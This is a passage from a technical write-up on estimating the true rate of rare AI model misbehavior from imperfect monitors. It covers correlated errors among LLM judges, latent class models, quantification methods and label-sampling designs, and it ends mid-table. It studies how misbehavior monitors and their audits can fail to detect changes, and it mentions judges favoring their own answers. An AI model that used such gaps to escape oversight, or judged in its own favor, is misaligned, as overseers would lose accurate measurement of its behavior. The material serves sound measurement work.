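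The data would not reveal the mistake, because a model with six unknowns fits six numbers perfectly whether or not the monitors' errors are independent. Adding a third monitor that makes the same errors on crime fiction wouldn't help much. In ordinary traffic alone, three such monitors would give an estimated rate of 29 per 100,000 and an apparent sensitivity of 89%. The fit would again be exact, with seven unknowns and seven numbers.

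#### A test on ordinary classifiers

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tried the Hui-Walter model on two public datasets whose true labels they could check afterwards. They trained each pair of classifiers on separate columns of the data to make the errors more independent. The 95% intervals missed the true prevalence in three of four populations:

| Population | Estimate | 95% interval | True prevalence |
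|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors, group 1 (malignant) | 81.9% | 69.3–94.7% | 63.5% |
| Tumors, group 2 (malignant) | 3.5% | 0–8.4% | 12.2% |
| Women (income above $50,000) | 8.4% | 6.6–10.3% | 11.0% |
| Men (income above $50,000) | 31.6% | 29.3–33.8% | 30.5% |

Slote and Lee call the results promising for rough estimates, and the two income estimates are close. But the model underestimated the income classifiers' false-positive rates, putting them at 0.8% and 1.0% when they were 5.8% and 9.4%. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because the model counts a false alarm as correct when both classifiers raise it. Using separate columns probably didn't prevent shared errors, since someone whose education suggests a high income often has an occupation that suggests one too.

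About 30% of men have incomes above the threshold, so an error of this size in f had little effect on the estimate. It would matter more for a rare behavior. If the running example's developer believed f was 10 per 100,000 instead of 100, the estimated true rate would be about 130 per 100,000, which is higher than the flag rate.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Evans advises choosing classifiers that work on different principles, so that they don't err for the same reasons. Studies published in 2026 suggest that using language models from different companies as monitors, the obvious way to follow this advice, gives much less independence than one would hope.

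Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On a safety dataset, where they were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

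A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

By this measure, the three frontier judges carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) similarly found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges when judging how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

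Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, a latent class model from 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates from agreement among the raters. Neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting the judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of equally accurate but independent judges. Both methods assume that judges err independently, so they can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct consensus.

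Hossain and colleagues found one combination with little overlap. Pairs of one frontier model and one small open-weight model (a model that anyone can download) had an average error correlation of only 0.07. For rare misbehavior, however, even that is too much. This is what the two-population calculation above returns for ordinary traffic, where the true rate is 20 per 100,000, at different correlations between the monitors' false alarms:

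| Correlation of false alarms | Shared false flags per million | Estimated true rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.07 | 71 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 36 |
| 0.56 | 560 | 108 |

With a correlation of 0.56, the model would count most false alarms as real and return nearly the raw flag rate of 116. The same correlation distorts the estimate more when errors are rare, because rare errors almost never overlap by chance. Judges that err 8% of the time share some errors by chance, and a correlation of 0.56 multiplies that overlap by seven or eight. For monitors that raise one false alarm per thousand, it multiplies the overlap by about 560.

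These correlations come from judges that erred on at least 7% of items, and they cover all kinds of error, not just false alarms. Errors could be more or less correlated among monitors that raise false alarms on only one in a thousand harmless conversations. My guess is that they would be more correlated, because a monitor this specific presumably avoids easy mistakes, and the harmless conversations that still trigger it may look like misbehavior to any model.

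#### Asking the same model again

Running one monitor several times on each conversation is cheaper than running several monitors. *Reconciling Binary Replicates* proves that averaging the repeated yes/no verdicts gives a biased prevalence estimate, no matter how many repeats there are. In the running example, the average converges on the flag rate. Taking the majority verdict for each conversation removes the bias as repeats increase, if each error rate is below 50% and the repeats err independently.

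In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested that independence. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers matched a reference solution, ten times each and with three different prompts. A model that misjudged an item once usually misjudged it again. On the set where half the answers were correct, repeated verdicts on the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

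The usual latent class model for repeated verdicts assumes that an item's number of positive verdicts follows one binomial distribution if the item is truly positive and another if it is not. In practice, the counts cluster at zero and ten out of ten. The latent class model treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the true value.

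Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial with a beta-binomial distribution. Every item gets its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, and one extra parameter describes how strongly repeated verdicts agree. In general, the model needs at least five verdicts per item instead of three. On the balanced dataset, its intervals contained the true prevalence and the true false-positive rate in 19 of 21 cases each. This coverage came with wide intervals, which averaged 53 percentage points for the false-positive rate.

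The model also does badly when the correlation among judges is high. In simulations with ten verdicts per item, intervals for the prevalence contained the true value 92% of the time at a correlation of 0.25, but 69% at 0.75 and 44% at 0.90. The median correlation among the real judges was about 0.7. As the correlation approaches 1, the extra verdicts become copies of the first, making it impossible to separate the true rate from the error rates.

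Labels helped much more than repeats. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels for 10% of items, the average error in estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points for judges that were better than chance. They acknowledge that this overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items so that the share of positives nearly matched that of the whole set. For a rare behavior, drawing such a sample would require already knowing roughly how common the behavior is. The lowest true prevalence in their study was 24%.

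### Models with dependence terms

If the monitors' errors overlap, a model can include two covariances for each pair of monitors, one for bad conversations and one for clean ones. This raises the number of unknowns from 6 to at least 8 for two monitors in two populations, and from 7 to 13 for three monitors in one population. The data still provide only 6 independent numbers in the first case and 7 in the second, so the remaining information must again come from the priors.

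The two-monitor example has about 229 joint flags, 80% sensitivity and independent misses. A developer that allows for anywhere from 0 to 100 shared false alarms per million estimates a true rate between 20 and 36 per 100,000. Labeling the conversations that both monitors flag would narrow that range, because the labels show directly how many joint flags are false, but collecting more traffic would not.

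With more monitors, the model has more data to fit each unknown. Four monitors run on one population give 15 observed frequencies to fit 9 unknowns if their errors are independent given the true label, which leaves some room to test that assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests looking for correlations between judges that remain after allowing for uncertainty in the true labels. If any remain, the analyst can add a common factor that affects all judges and, if that is not enough, a separate term for each pair, as in an Ising model. The paper leaves open when the fitted parameters lead to correct decisions.

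A good fit is weak evidence that a model assumes the right dependence between errors. Subtil and colleagues cite work by Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, who showed that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the same data equally well and still give different error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore gives a range instead of a single estimate. It argues that language models share so much training data and so many training methods that their errors could depend on each other in any way. Without independence, agreement between models can't determine the prevalence, and only outside limits on sensitivity and specificity can bound it. The result is a range of true rates, like the one a developer can calculate from one monitor with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

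Ranking models by how often they misbehave requires less information than estimating their true rates. By the flag-rate equation, p = f + J·θ, a monitor with J above 0 and the same error rates on every model will flag the worst model most often, even if those error rates are unknown. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove this for judges that give one of two scores and show that it fails for three or more scores. If a judge may favor its own answers, they need at least two judges and four models to recover the ranking.

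They also built a Bayesian method that puts priors on the judges' error rates and varies how strong those priors are. Its intervals contained the true ranks substantially more often than those of methods that consider only sampling error. Rankings were robust to doubts about the judges on some benchmarks but not on others, such as the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The assumption that error rates are constant remains the weak point, as Fiedler's results showed. For rare misbehavior, a small change in the false-positive rate f can reverse a ranking. If one model has a true rate of 20 per 100,000 and another 10, the monitor will flag the better model more often once its false-positive rate on that model is 8% higher than on the other.

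## What does quantification learning add?

Many monitors give each conversation a score, such as a probability of misbehavior, and flag those that score above a threshold. The methods described so far mostly use only the flag. Quantification learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates the share of items in each class instead of labelling individual items, includes methods that also use the scores. For rare misbehavior, using the highest scores can make an estimate several times more precise. But researchers have mostly tested these methods at rates of 1% or more, and some choices that work well at those rates do badly at 20 per 100,000.

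### A worse classifier can be a better counter

The computer scientist George Forman coined the term "quantification" in 2005 and published the main early methods by 2008. He treated counting as a separate task because a good classifier can still produce inaccurate counts.

Suppose one monitor catches 190 of the running example's 200 bad conversations and raises 100 false alarms. It makes 110 mistakes and flags 290 conversations, 45% more than the true number. Another monitor catches 100 and raises 100 false alarms. It makes 200 mistakes but flags exactly 200 conversations, because its false alarms and missed cases happen to cancel out at this true rate.

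*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compares the main methods. The simplest, classify and count, uses the flag rate p as its estimate of the true rate. Adjusted classify and count is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which several fields have discovered independently. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* (Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues) traces it to a 1966 epidemiology paper and a 1982 paper on sorting machines.

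Both methods have versions that replace flags with scores. Probabilistic classify and count reports the average score. The adjusted version corrects that average in the same way as before:

θ = (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the average score over all traffic, s₀ the average over labelled clean conversations and s₁ the average over labelled bad ones.

Another family of methods matches whole distributions of scores. The analyst sorts the scores into bins and looks for the θ that makes the two sides of this formula as similar as possible:

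share of traffic in each bin ≈ θ·(share of bad conversations in it) + (1 − θ)·(share of clean conversations in it)

One such method, HDy, measures similarity with the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. DyS generalizes HDy by letting the analyst choose the distance measure. Forman's median sweep instead applies the Rogan-Gladen correction at many thresholds and reports the median.

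### The expectation-maximization correction

In 2002, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a method that adjusts the scores themselves. A score that is right on the monitor's training data is wrong on traffic where misbehavior is much rarer. If π is the share of bad conversations in the training data, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [θ/(1 − θ)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

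where the odds are the probability that a conversation is bad divided by the probability that it is clean.

Take a score of 0.99 from a monitor trained on balanced data, so that π is 0.5 and the last term is 1. The old odds are 99 to 1. At a true rate of 20 per 100,000, the new odds are 99 × 0.0002, or 0.0198, which is a probability of about 0.019. A conversation that looked almost certainly bad is therefore 98% likely to be clean. Higher scores change less:

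| Score on balanced data | Probability at 20 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.9% |
| 0.999 | 17% |
| 0.9998 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 67% |

The developer doesn't know θ, so the method starts with θ = π. It then adjusts every score, takes the average of the adjusted scores as the new θ, and repeats these two steps until θ stops changing.

Suppose the running example's monitor gives every flag a score of 0.9988 and every pass a score of 0.167, which are the correct probabilities on balanced data. The first average, which is also the estimate from probabilistic classify and count, is 16.8%, more than 800 times the true rate. The next two averages are 4.0% and 0.94%. The estimate is 40 per 100,000 after ten rounds and 24 after twenty, and it settles at 20. With only two possible scores, the method gives the same answer as Rogan-Gladen whenever that answer lies between 0 and 1.

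Software can stop this process too early. A common rule is to stop when θ changes by less than one in a million. In this example, that rule would give an estimate about 4% too high. At a true rate of 2 per 100,000, it would give about 5 per 100,000. A developer measuring rare misbehavior should set a much smaller tolerance.

The method also needs accurate scores at the top of the scale. If a monitor gives 0.999 to conversations that should get 0.99, the adjusted probability is 17% instead of 1.9%. Rounding can cause the same kind of error. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability, rounded to two decimals, for each option in a list. A score of 0.999 becomes 1.00, and the correction leaves a probability of 1 unchanged however rare the behavior is.

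A prompted language model wasn't trained on a labelled dataset with a known share of bad conversations, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on a development set as a stand-in for π. They tested this on five datasets, including one containing hateful and offensive posts, and changed how common each class was. On the posts, the correction reduced the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The gap had been 28 points before the class shares changed, and recalibrating with labelled data reduced it far more. They measured calibration rather than errors in the estimated class shares, so the study doesn't show how well the method would count hateful posts.

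### Using more than one threshold

Suppose the running example's monitor sorts its flags into high and medium scores:

| Score | Bad conversations | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 980 |
| Low (passed) | 40 | 998,800 |

Counting only high scores as flags lowers sensitivity (Se) from 80% to 50%, but it also lowers the false-positive rate (f) from 100 to 2 per 100,000. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 20 per 100,000, but a 10% error in f now moves that estimate by 0.4 per 100,000 instead of 12.5. If people have labelled 10,000 clean conversations, the standard error due to f falls from about 40 per 100,000 to 9. With 100 labelled bad conversations, the standard error due to Se rises only from 1 to 2 per 100,000.

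The best threshold for counting may therefore be much stricter than the best one for catching cases. Once the threshold is strict, the other scores add little precision. If the developer knew all the shares in the table exactly, an estimate from a million conversations would have a standard error of 4.3 per 100,000 with the original threshold, 2.2 with the strict one, and 2.1 with all three score bands.

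The other scores help check whether the assumed error rates are right. A single threshold gives one flag rate, and the correction turns this into an estimate even if the error rates are wrong. Three score bands give two independent proportions from which to estimate one unknown, so the estimates can disagree. If false alarms with medium scores rise by a fifth, the original threshold gives an estimate of 45 per 100,000, while the strict one still gives 20. The developer then knows that something besides the true rate has changed.

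### Which changes the methods tolerate

When a developer reuses old labels, score matching, the adjusted average and expectation-maximization need the score distributions of bad conversations and of clean ones to each stay the same, just as Rogan-Gladen needs stable error rates. Probabilistic classify and count instead needs a stable calibration curve, which gives the chance that a conversation with a given score is bad, just as double sampling needs a stable precision.

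| What changes | What can still work |
|---|---|
| Only the true rate (label shift) | Rogan-Gladen, the adjusted average, score matching, expectation-maximization |
| The mix of content, while similar content stays equally likely to be bad (covariate shift) | The average score, if well calibrated on the new traffic |
| The mix of subtypes within the bad or the clean class | Label-shift methods, if the analyst treats each subtype as its own class |
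| What counts as misbehavior (concept shift) | None of these methods without new labels |

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives disease surveys as an example of label shift. Its example of covariate shift is an opinion survey whose training data come from a different part of the population.

González and colleagues tested label shift on Amazon product reviews. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500, varying that share in both. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

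| Method | Same share in training and test | Shares 50 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 3.5 | 17 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 2.6 | 9 |
| Average score | 11.1 | 16 |
| Adjusted average score | 1.7 | 4 |
| DyS | 1.6 | 3 |
| Expectation-maximization | 1.4 | 3 |

Adjusted classify and count did worse than the other corrections mainly because it made occasional very large errors when one class made up only 2% of the training data. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the denominator Se − f was below 0.05. González and colleagues found no method that was robust to every kind of change they simulated.

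Changes within a class are easy to overlook because the definition of misbehavior and the monitor both stay the same. Suppose half of the 200 bad conversations are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor detects 95% of the blatant ones and 65% of the subtle ones. If the subtle cases double, the true rate rises to 30 per 100,000 and Rogan-Gladen gives 28, which is close enough for most purposes. A change in the mix of clean conversations causes a much larger error. In the earlier role-play example, if role-play grows from 5% to 6% of traffic, the estimate rises from 20 to 32.5 per 100,000 even though the model behaves as before.

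### Carrying old labels to new data

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong kind of stability. They created a base dataset and a target dataset of 20,000 items each, and labelled up to 2,000 base items, spread across the range of scores. They then estimated the target rate by score matching and by applying the base dataset's calibration curve to the new scores:

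| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True rate | Score matching | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate under the right assumption. Its estimate was useless under the wrong one, while the strong classifier's was off by a few points. A better monitor therefore reduces the error caused by choosing the wrong assumption.

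Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They used Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, and about 3,460 crowdworker-labelled comments from August 2021. They estimated that about 13% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. For example, late in the year, Twitter's estimated rate was lower than Reddit's under score matching but higher under the calibration curve.

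In May 2022, Perspective API began giving lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments and fitted a new calibration curve. The estimates from the calibration curve stayed about the same, while those from score matching fell sharply. Since toxicity probably hadn't changed overnight, they take this as evidence for the calibration curve. They also suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the two estimates agree.

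For rare misbehavior, that check could favor a method because its estimates hardly change. In the earlier comparison, misbehavior doubled from 20 to 40 per 100,000, but double sampling with old labels, which is a calibration curve with two points, gave an estimate of 22. Two monitors used this way would produce estimates that agree but miss most of the increase.

Sadinle and colleagues at Amazon instead reuse error rates from an earlier date to estimate what share of customers' visits goes to products with faulty information. Human auditors check a sample at a baseline date to measure the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate. On later dates, the researchers use these rates in the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct the share of visits that goes to flagged products. This requires the error rates to stay constant over time and to be the same for popular and unpopular products.

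In simulated catalogs of a million products, with audits of 500 to 2,000, the classifier caught between 50% and 90% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of sound products. The uncorrected estimate was up to 350% too high. With median sweep, the average estimate was within about 6% of the truth, and intervals from repeated resampling of the audit contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

They plan to repeat the audit every month at first and test whether the error rates have changed. If several audits in a row find no significant change, they lengthen the interval between audits. This schedule is reasonable for a classifier that flags 5% of sound products, but not for the running example's monitor. An audit of 2,000 conversations would contain about two false alarms. If f rose by a fifth, enough to move the corrected estimate from 20 to 45 per 100,000, the expected number would rise only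 to 2.4. The audits would almost never detect this change, so the developer would lengthen the interval despite it.

### Do the results hold for rare misbehavior?

Benchmarks usually follow a procedure that Forman proposed in 2005. Researchers take a labelled dataset and remove items from one class until the other has the share they want, typically working through an evenly spaced grid such as 0, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Rare classes get little attention on such a grid:

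| Study | Test rates above zero | Items per test set |
|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | 10–100% | 500 |
| Schumacher and colleagues | 1–90% | Varies by dataset |
| Igiraneza and colleagues | 1–100%, on their own grid | 250–4,000 |
| Wu and Resnick, simulations | 33–60% | 20,000 |
| Sadinle and colleagues | 1.25–33.75% | 1,000,000 |

None of these designs deliberately tests a rate between zero and 1%. Most of the test sets are also too small to test a rate below 0.1%, since the lowest possible rate above zero in a set of 250 items is 0.4%. The credit card fraud experiment described earlier had a rate of 0.16%, but it tested prediction-powered estimates rather than quantification methods.

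*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) is the largest of these benchmarks, testing 24 methods on 40 datasets. Median sweep, DyS and a method that picks the threshold with the largest J did best for two classes. Averaged over all datasets and settings, median sweep was off by about 5 percentage points, expectation-maximization by 7, adjusted classify and count by 14, and classify and count by 26. An error of 5 points is more than 250 times the true rate in the running example. Absolute error is also a poor measure at such low rates, because a method that always estimated zero would be off by only 0.02 points.

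The winning methods also make choices that don't suit rare behavior. In the three-band example, choosing the threshold with the largest J would select the original one (0.80 against 0.50), even though its standard error due to f is more than four times as large. Median sweep would have a similar problem with a finely graded score if most of its thresholds let through far more false alarms than there are cases. Schumacher and colleagues and González and colleagues both used DyS with ten score bins. If these bins have equal width and the scores are correct for balanced data, the high band has a score of 0.99996 and the medium band 0.997, so both fall into the top bin and DyS can't distinguish them.

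In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) avoid that last problem by giving each bin the same number of labelled items. Their Precise Quantifier is a Bayesian model that estimates the true rate together with the share of bad and clean items in each of eight bins. Shifting all scores toward "bad" made equal-width bins less accurate but did not affect theirs, because the order of the scores stayed the same. This matters for language models, whose scores are often too confident.

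The new method was tested against 11 others on simulated data, HIV antibody resistance, and product and film reviews. Most tests used 101 true rates from 0 to 100%, with ten test sets for each. The new method generally gave the narrowest 90% intervals that still contained the true rate often enough, provided that the classifier was good (AUROC of at least 0.86) and there was more than one labelled item for every two test items. Expectation-maximization gave the second-narrowest intervals, and its estimates on the reviews were slightly more accurate than the new method's.

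A developer with a million conversations and a few thousand labels has far fewer than one label for every two conversations, so the advantage in precision may disappear. The number of clean labels is a bigger limitation. In the main simulations, 500 of the 1,000 labelled items were clean. If none of 500 clean conversations falls into the top bin, the false-positive rate there could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 30 times the true rate in the running example.

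Recent work has not focused on rates this low either. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that beats expectation-maximization, but tests it on standard image datasets with ten classes. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) applies quantification to moderation. It states that nobody had yet discussed using quantification to monitor online content, although Wu and Resnick had published their toxicity estimates the year before. Those estimates were around 10%, about 500 times the rate in the running example.

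## Which conversations should people label?

Every correction so far depends on conversations that people have labelled, and the choice of conversations can matter more than the choice of formula. People need to label both conversations that the monitor flags and some that it passes. Misbehavior is concentrated in the flagged conversations. For estimating the part of the true rate that the monitor catches, 400 labelled flags are as informative as 400,000 labels on random conversations. Labels on passed conversations are needed to estimate the part that the monitor misses.

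### Why reading only the flags misleads

Suppose reviewers in the running example read all 1,160 flagged conversations and no others, and find 160 bad ones. The monitor flagged all of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 160/160, or 100%, when it is actually 80%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because it arises when doctors mainly verify the diagnoses of patients who tested positive. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on the problem and shows that it also affects audits of language models.

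Reading some passed conversations doesn't remove the bias if the developer simply pools the results. If reviewers also read a random 1% of the passed conversations, they will find 0.4 of the 40 missed cases on average, and the pooled estimate of sensitivity will be 160/160.4, still almost 100%. The pooled share of bad conversations is 1.4%, 72 times the true rate. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) notes that platforms often oversample suspicious items on purpose, so gaps of this size are common.

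The fix is to weight each labelled conversation by one over its inclusion probability, which is its chance of being drawn. Reviewers read every flagged conversation, so each counts once. A passed conversation had a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn, so each missed case the reviewers find counts as 100. The estimated number of bad conversations is then 160 + 0.4 × 100 = 200 on average, which is correct, but a single sample will rarely be so close. Two-thirds of samples contain no missed case, and the estimated sensitivity is again 100%. If a sample contains one, the estimate is 62%.

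The weights work only if the conversations people read were chosen at random. Choi and colleagues drop that assumption and calculate the range of true rates consistent with the labels, allowing each unread conversation to have any label. If the developer's staff read every flagged conversation and no others, the developer would know only that the true rate is between 16 per 100,000 (0.016%) and 99.9%.

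### Dividing labels among score bands

Stratified sampling puts this into practice. The developer sorts conversations into bands by the monitor's verdict or score and draws a random sample from each band. If W is a band's share of all traffic, y the share of its labelled conversations that are bad, and m its number of labels, then

θ = sum over bands of W·y

Var(θ) = sum over bands of W²·y(1 − y)/m

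With two bands, flagged and passed, the estimate is still given by the double-sampling formula p·a + (1 − p)·b, but the developer now decides how many labels each band gets.

The flagged band holds 0.116% of the traffic, and 13.8% of its conversations are bad. If reviewers read 400 flagged conversations, they can expect to find about 55 bad ones, and the band's contribution to the true rate is 16.0 ± 3.9 per 100,000 (a 95% interval). This interval ignores the finite-population correction, which would narrow it because the 400 conversations are a third of the band. A developer who wants to describe only these million conversations, not the underlying rate, could apply the correction and report ± 3.2.

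By contrast, 400 labels drawn at random from all traffic would contain no bad conversation 92% of the time. If they contained one, the estimate would jump to 250 per 100,000.

Finer bands help further. With the three-band monitor from the discussion of quantification, splitting the same 400 labels between 62 high-scoring and 338 medium-scoring conversations would narrow the interval from ± 3.9 to ± 2.8. Reaching ± 2.8 without the extra band would take almost twice as many labels.

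The rule behind that split is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. One more label in a band lowers the variance by about W²·y(1 − y)/m². If that gain is larger in one band than in another, moving a label there improves the estimate, so the best division makes the gains equal. This happens when

m is proportional to W·√(y(1 − y))

A band therefore deserves more labels if it is large or if its conversations are hard to predict. In the running example, the passed band is very predictable but so large that it should get about 16 labels for every one in the flagged band. Here is what 2,000 labels achieve under three divisions:

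| Division | Flagged | Passed | Standard error per 100,000 | Chance of finding a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 2 | 1,998 | 30 | 8% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 4% |
| Neyman | 119 | 1,881 | 15 | 7% |

Choi and colleagues found a different ranking when they estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on a multiple-choice benchmark, using the model's stated confidence to form the bands. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points for equal division and about 2.4 for each of the other two methods. The model was right 81% of the time, so no small band held most of the wrong answers, and equal division wasted labels on nearly empty bands. When misbehavior is rare, though, a tiny band holds most of the cases, and dividing labels in proportion to traffic gives that band almost none.

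Neyman allocation requires the shares y, which the developer is trying to estimate. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers and divide labels in proportion to traffic instead. This seems too cautious for a monitor of rare misbehavior, because a poor guess of the shares adds little error. If the developer in the running example guessed that missed cases were four times as common as they are, or a quarter as common, the standard error would rise only from 15.0 to 15.2.

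### Letting the score set the odds

If the monitor gives a graded score, each conversation can have its own chance of being read. Two classic estimators turn such a sample into a rate. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for samples in which the same conversation can come up more than once:

θ = average over all draws of label ÷ (N × draw probability)

where N is the number of conversations in the traffic and the label is 1 for a bad conversation and 0 for a clean one. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is for samples without repeats:

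θ = (1/N) × sum over labelled conversations of label ÷ inclusion probability

Neither requires an accurate monitor. A bad conversation with a 1 in 50 chance of selection appears in one sample out of 50 and counts as 50 when it does, so on average it counts once. This is true even if the score used to set that chance was poor, although a poor score makes the estimate less precise.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of labeling a conversation should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given the language model's output. For rare behavior, this standard deviation is close to the square root of the probability that the conversation is bad. In the running example, a flagged conversation is about 3,400 times as likely to be bad as a passed one, but reviewers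 should be only about 54 times as likely to label it.

Gao and colleagues also give every item a minimum chance of selection. Without this minimum, a developer might exclude all conversations with very low scores. If 10 of the 40 missed cases had such scores, the estimate would settle at 19 per 100,000 instead of 20, however many labels people added. Weighting could not correct the error, because the excluded conversations would never be labeled.

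#### When one conversation decides the result

A floor keeps the estimate unbiased but creates very large weights. Under the Neyman division above, each labelled conversation from the flagged band represents about 10 conversations, and each one from the passed band represents 531. Each missed case that reviewers find therefore adds 53 per 100,000 to the estimate. In 93% of samples they find none, and the estimate is around 16. In most of the others they find one, and the estimate is around 69. The average over all samples is exactly 20, but hardly any sample gives an estimate close to that.

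Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with an effective sample size, usually the version named after Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of labels if all the weights are the same and falls toward 1 as a few weights dominate. For this sample it is about 1,885 out of 2,000, but this high figure is misleading because the formula covers all labelled conversations, and nearly all of them are clean ones with the same weight. Applied only to the bad conversations in a sample with one missed case, the formula gives about 1.7. A developer should therefore also report how many bad conversations the sample contains and the largest weight among them.

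Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call one clean conversation in 10,000 bad, the expected number of false cases among the 1,881 passed conversations is 0.19, compared with 0.075 real ones. Most of the "missed cases" they found would then be errors. Several people should independently check every case found among the passed conversations before it enters the estimate.

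### Pinterest's daily measurement

The most complete published account of such a system comes from Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues have estimated the share of views that go to forbidden content every day for over a year. Each post gets the sampling weight

weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, and ε is the floor. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and both are 1 in production. Posts without a score, such as new ones, get a typical value like the day's median so that they stay eligible.

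The program draws the sample in one pass through the day's posts. It gives each post a random number between 0 and 1, divides the negative logarithm of that number by the post's weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. The score affects which posts are labeled but not what label they get. With both exponents at 1, the views cancel out of the estimate, and a violating post counts roughly in proportion to 1/score. A violating post that the enforcement models scored at 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one scored at 0.9.

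A language model labels the sampled posts. It receives the images and text, an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and instructions to return a label, a short reason and a confidence. This costs about 95% less per label than human review. Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with experts' labels on a "gold set" and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people keep labelling a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest refreshes the gold sets to check for changes.

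The gold-set results show how much the choice of labeller matters. They compare each labeller with a single trained reviewer, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

| Labeller | Policy area A, points of F1 | Policy area B, points of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Majority of three language-model calls | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
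| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |

In area A, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the clean posts. Gold sets probably contain many borderline posts, so the reviewer's rate on ordinary content should be much lower. But it would have to be more than 100 times lower for a reviewer's false alarms to be rarer than the cases in the running example.

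Sampling weights don't correct such errors. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, which distort a low rate far more than missed cases do. It uses the rule described earlier to decide when to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If experts confirm a bias, it also recalculates the estimates for the affected days.

#### What the weighting gains

In production, weighting by score as well as views raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, with violations in about 0.5% of views, and drew samples of 10,000 with different exponents on the score:

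| Exponent γ | Interval width, compared with γ = 0 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
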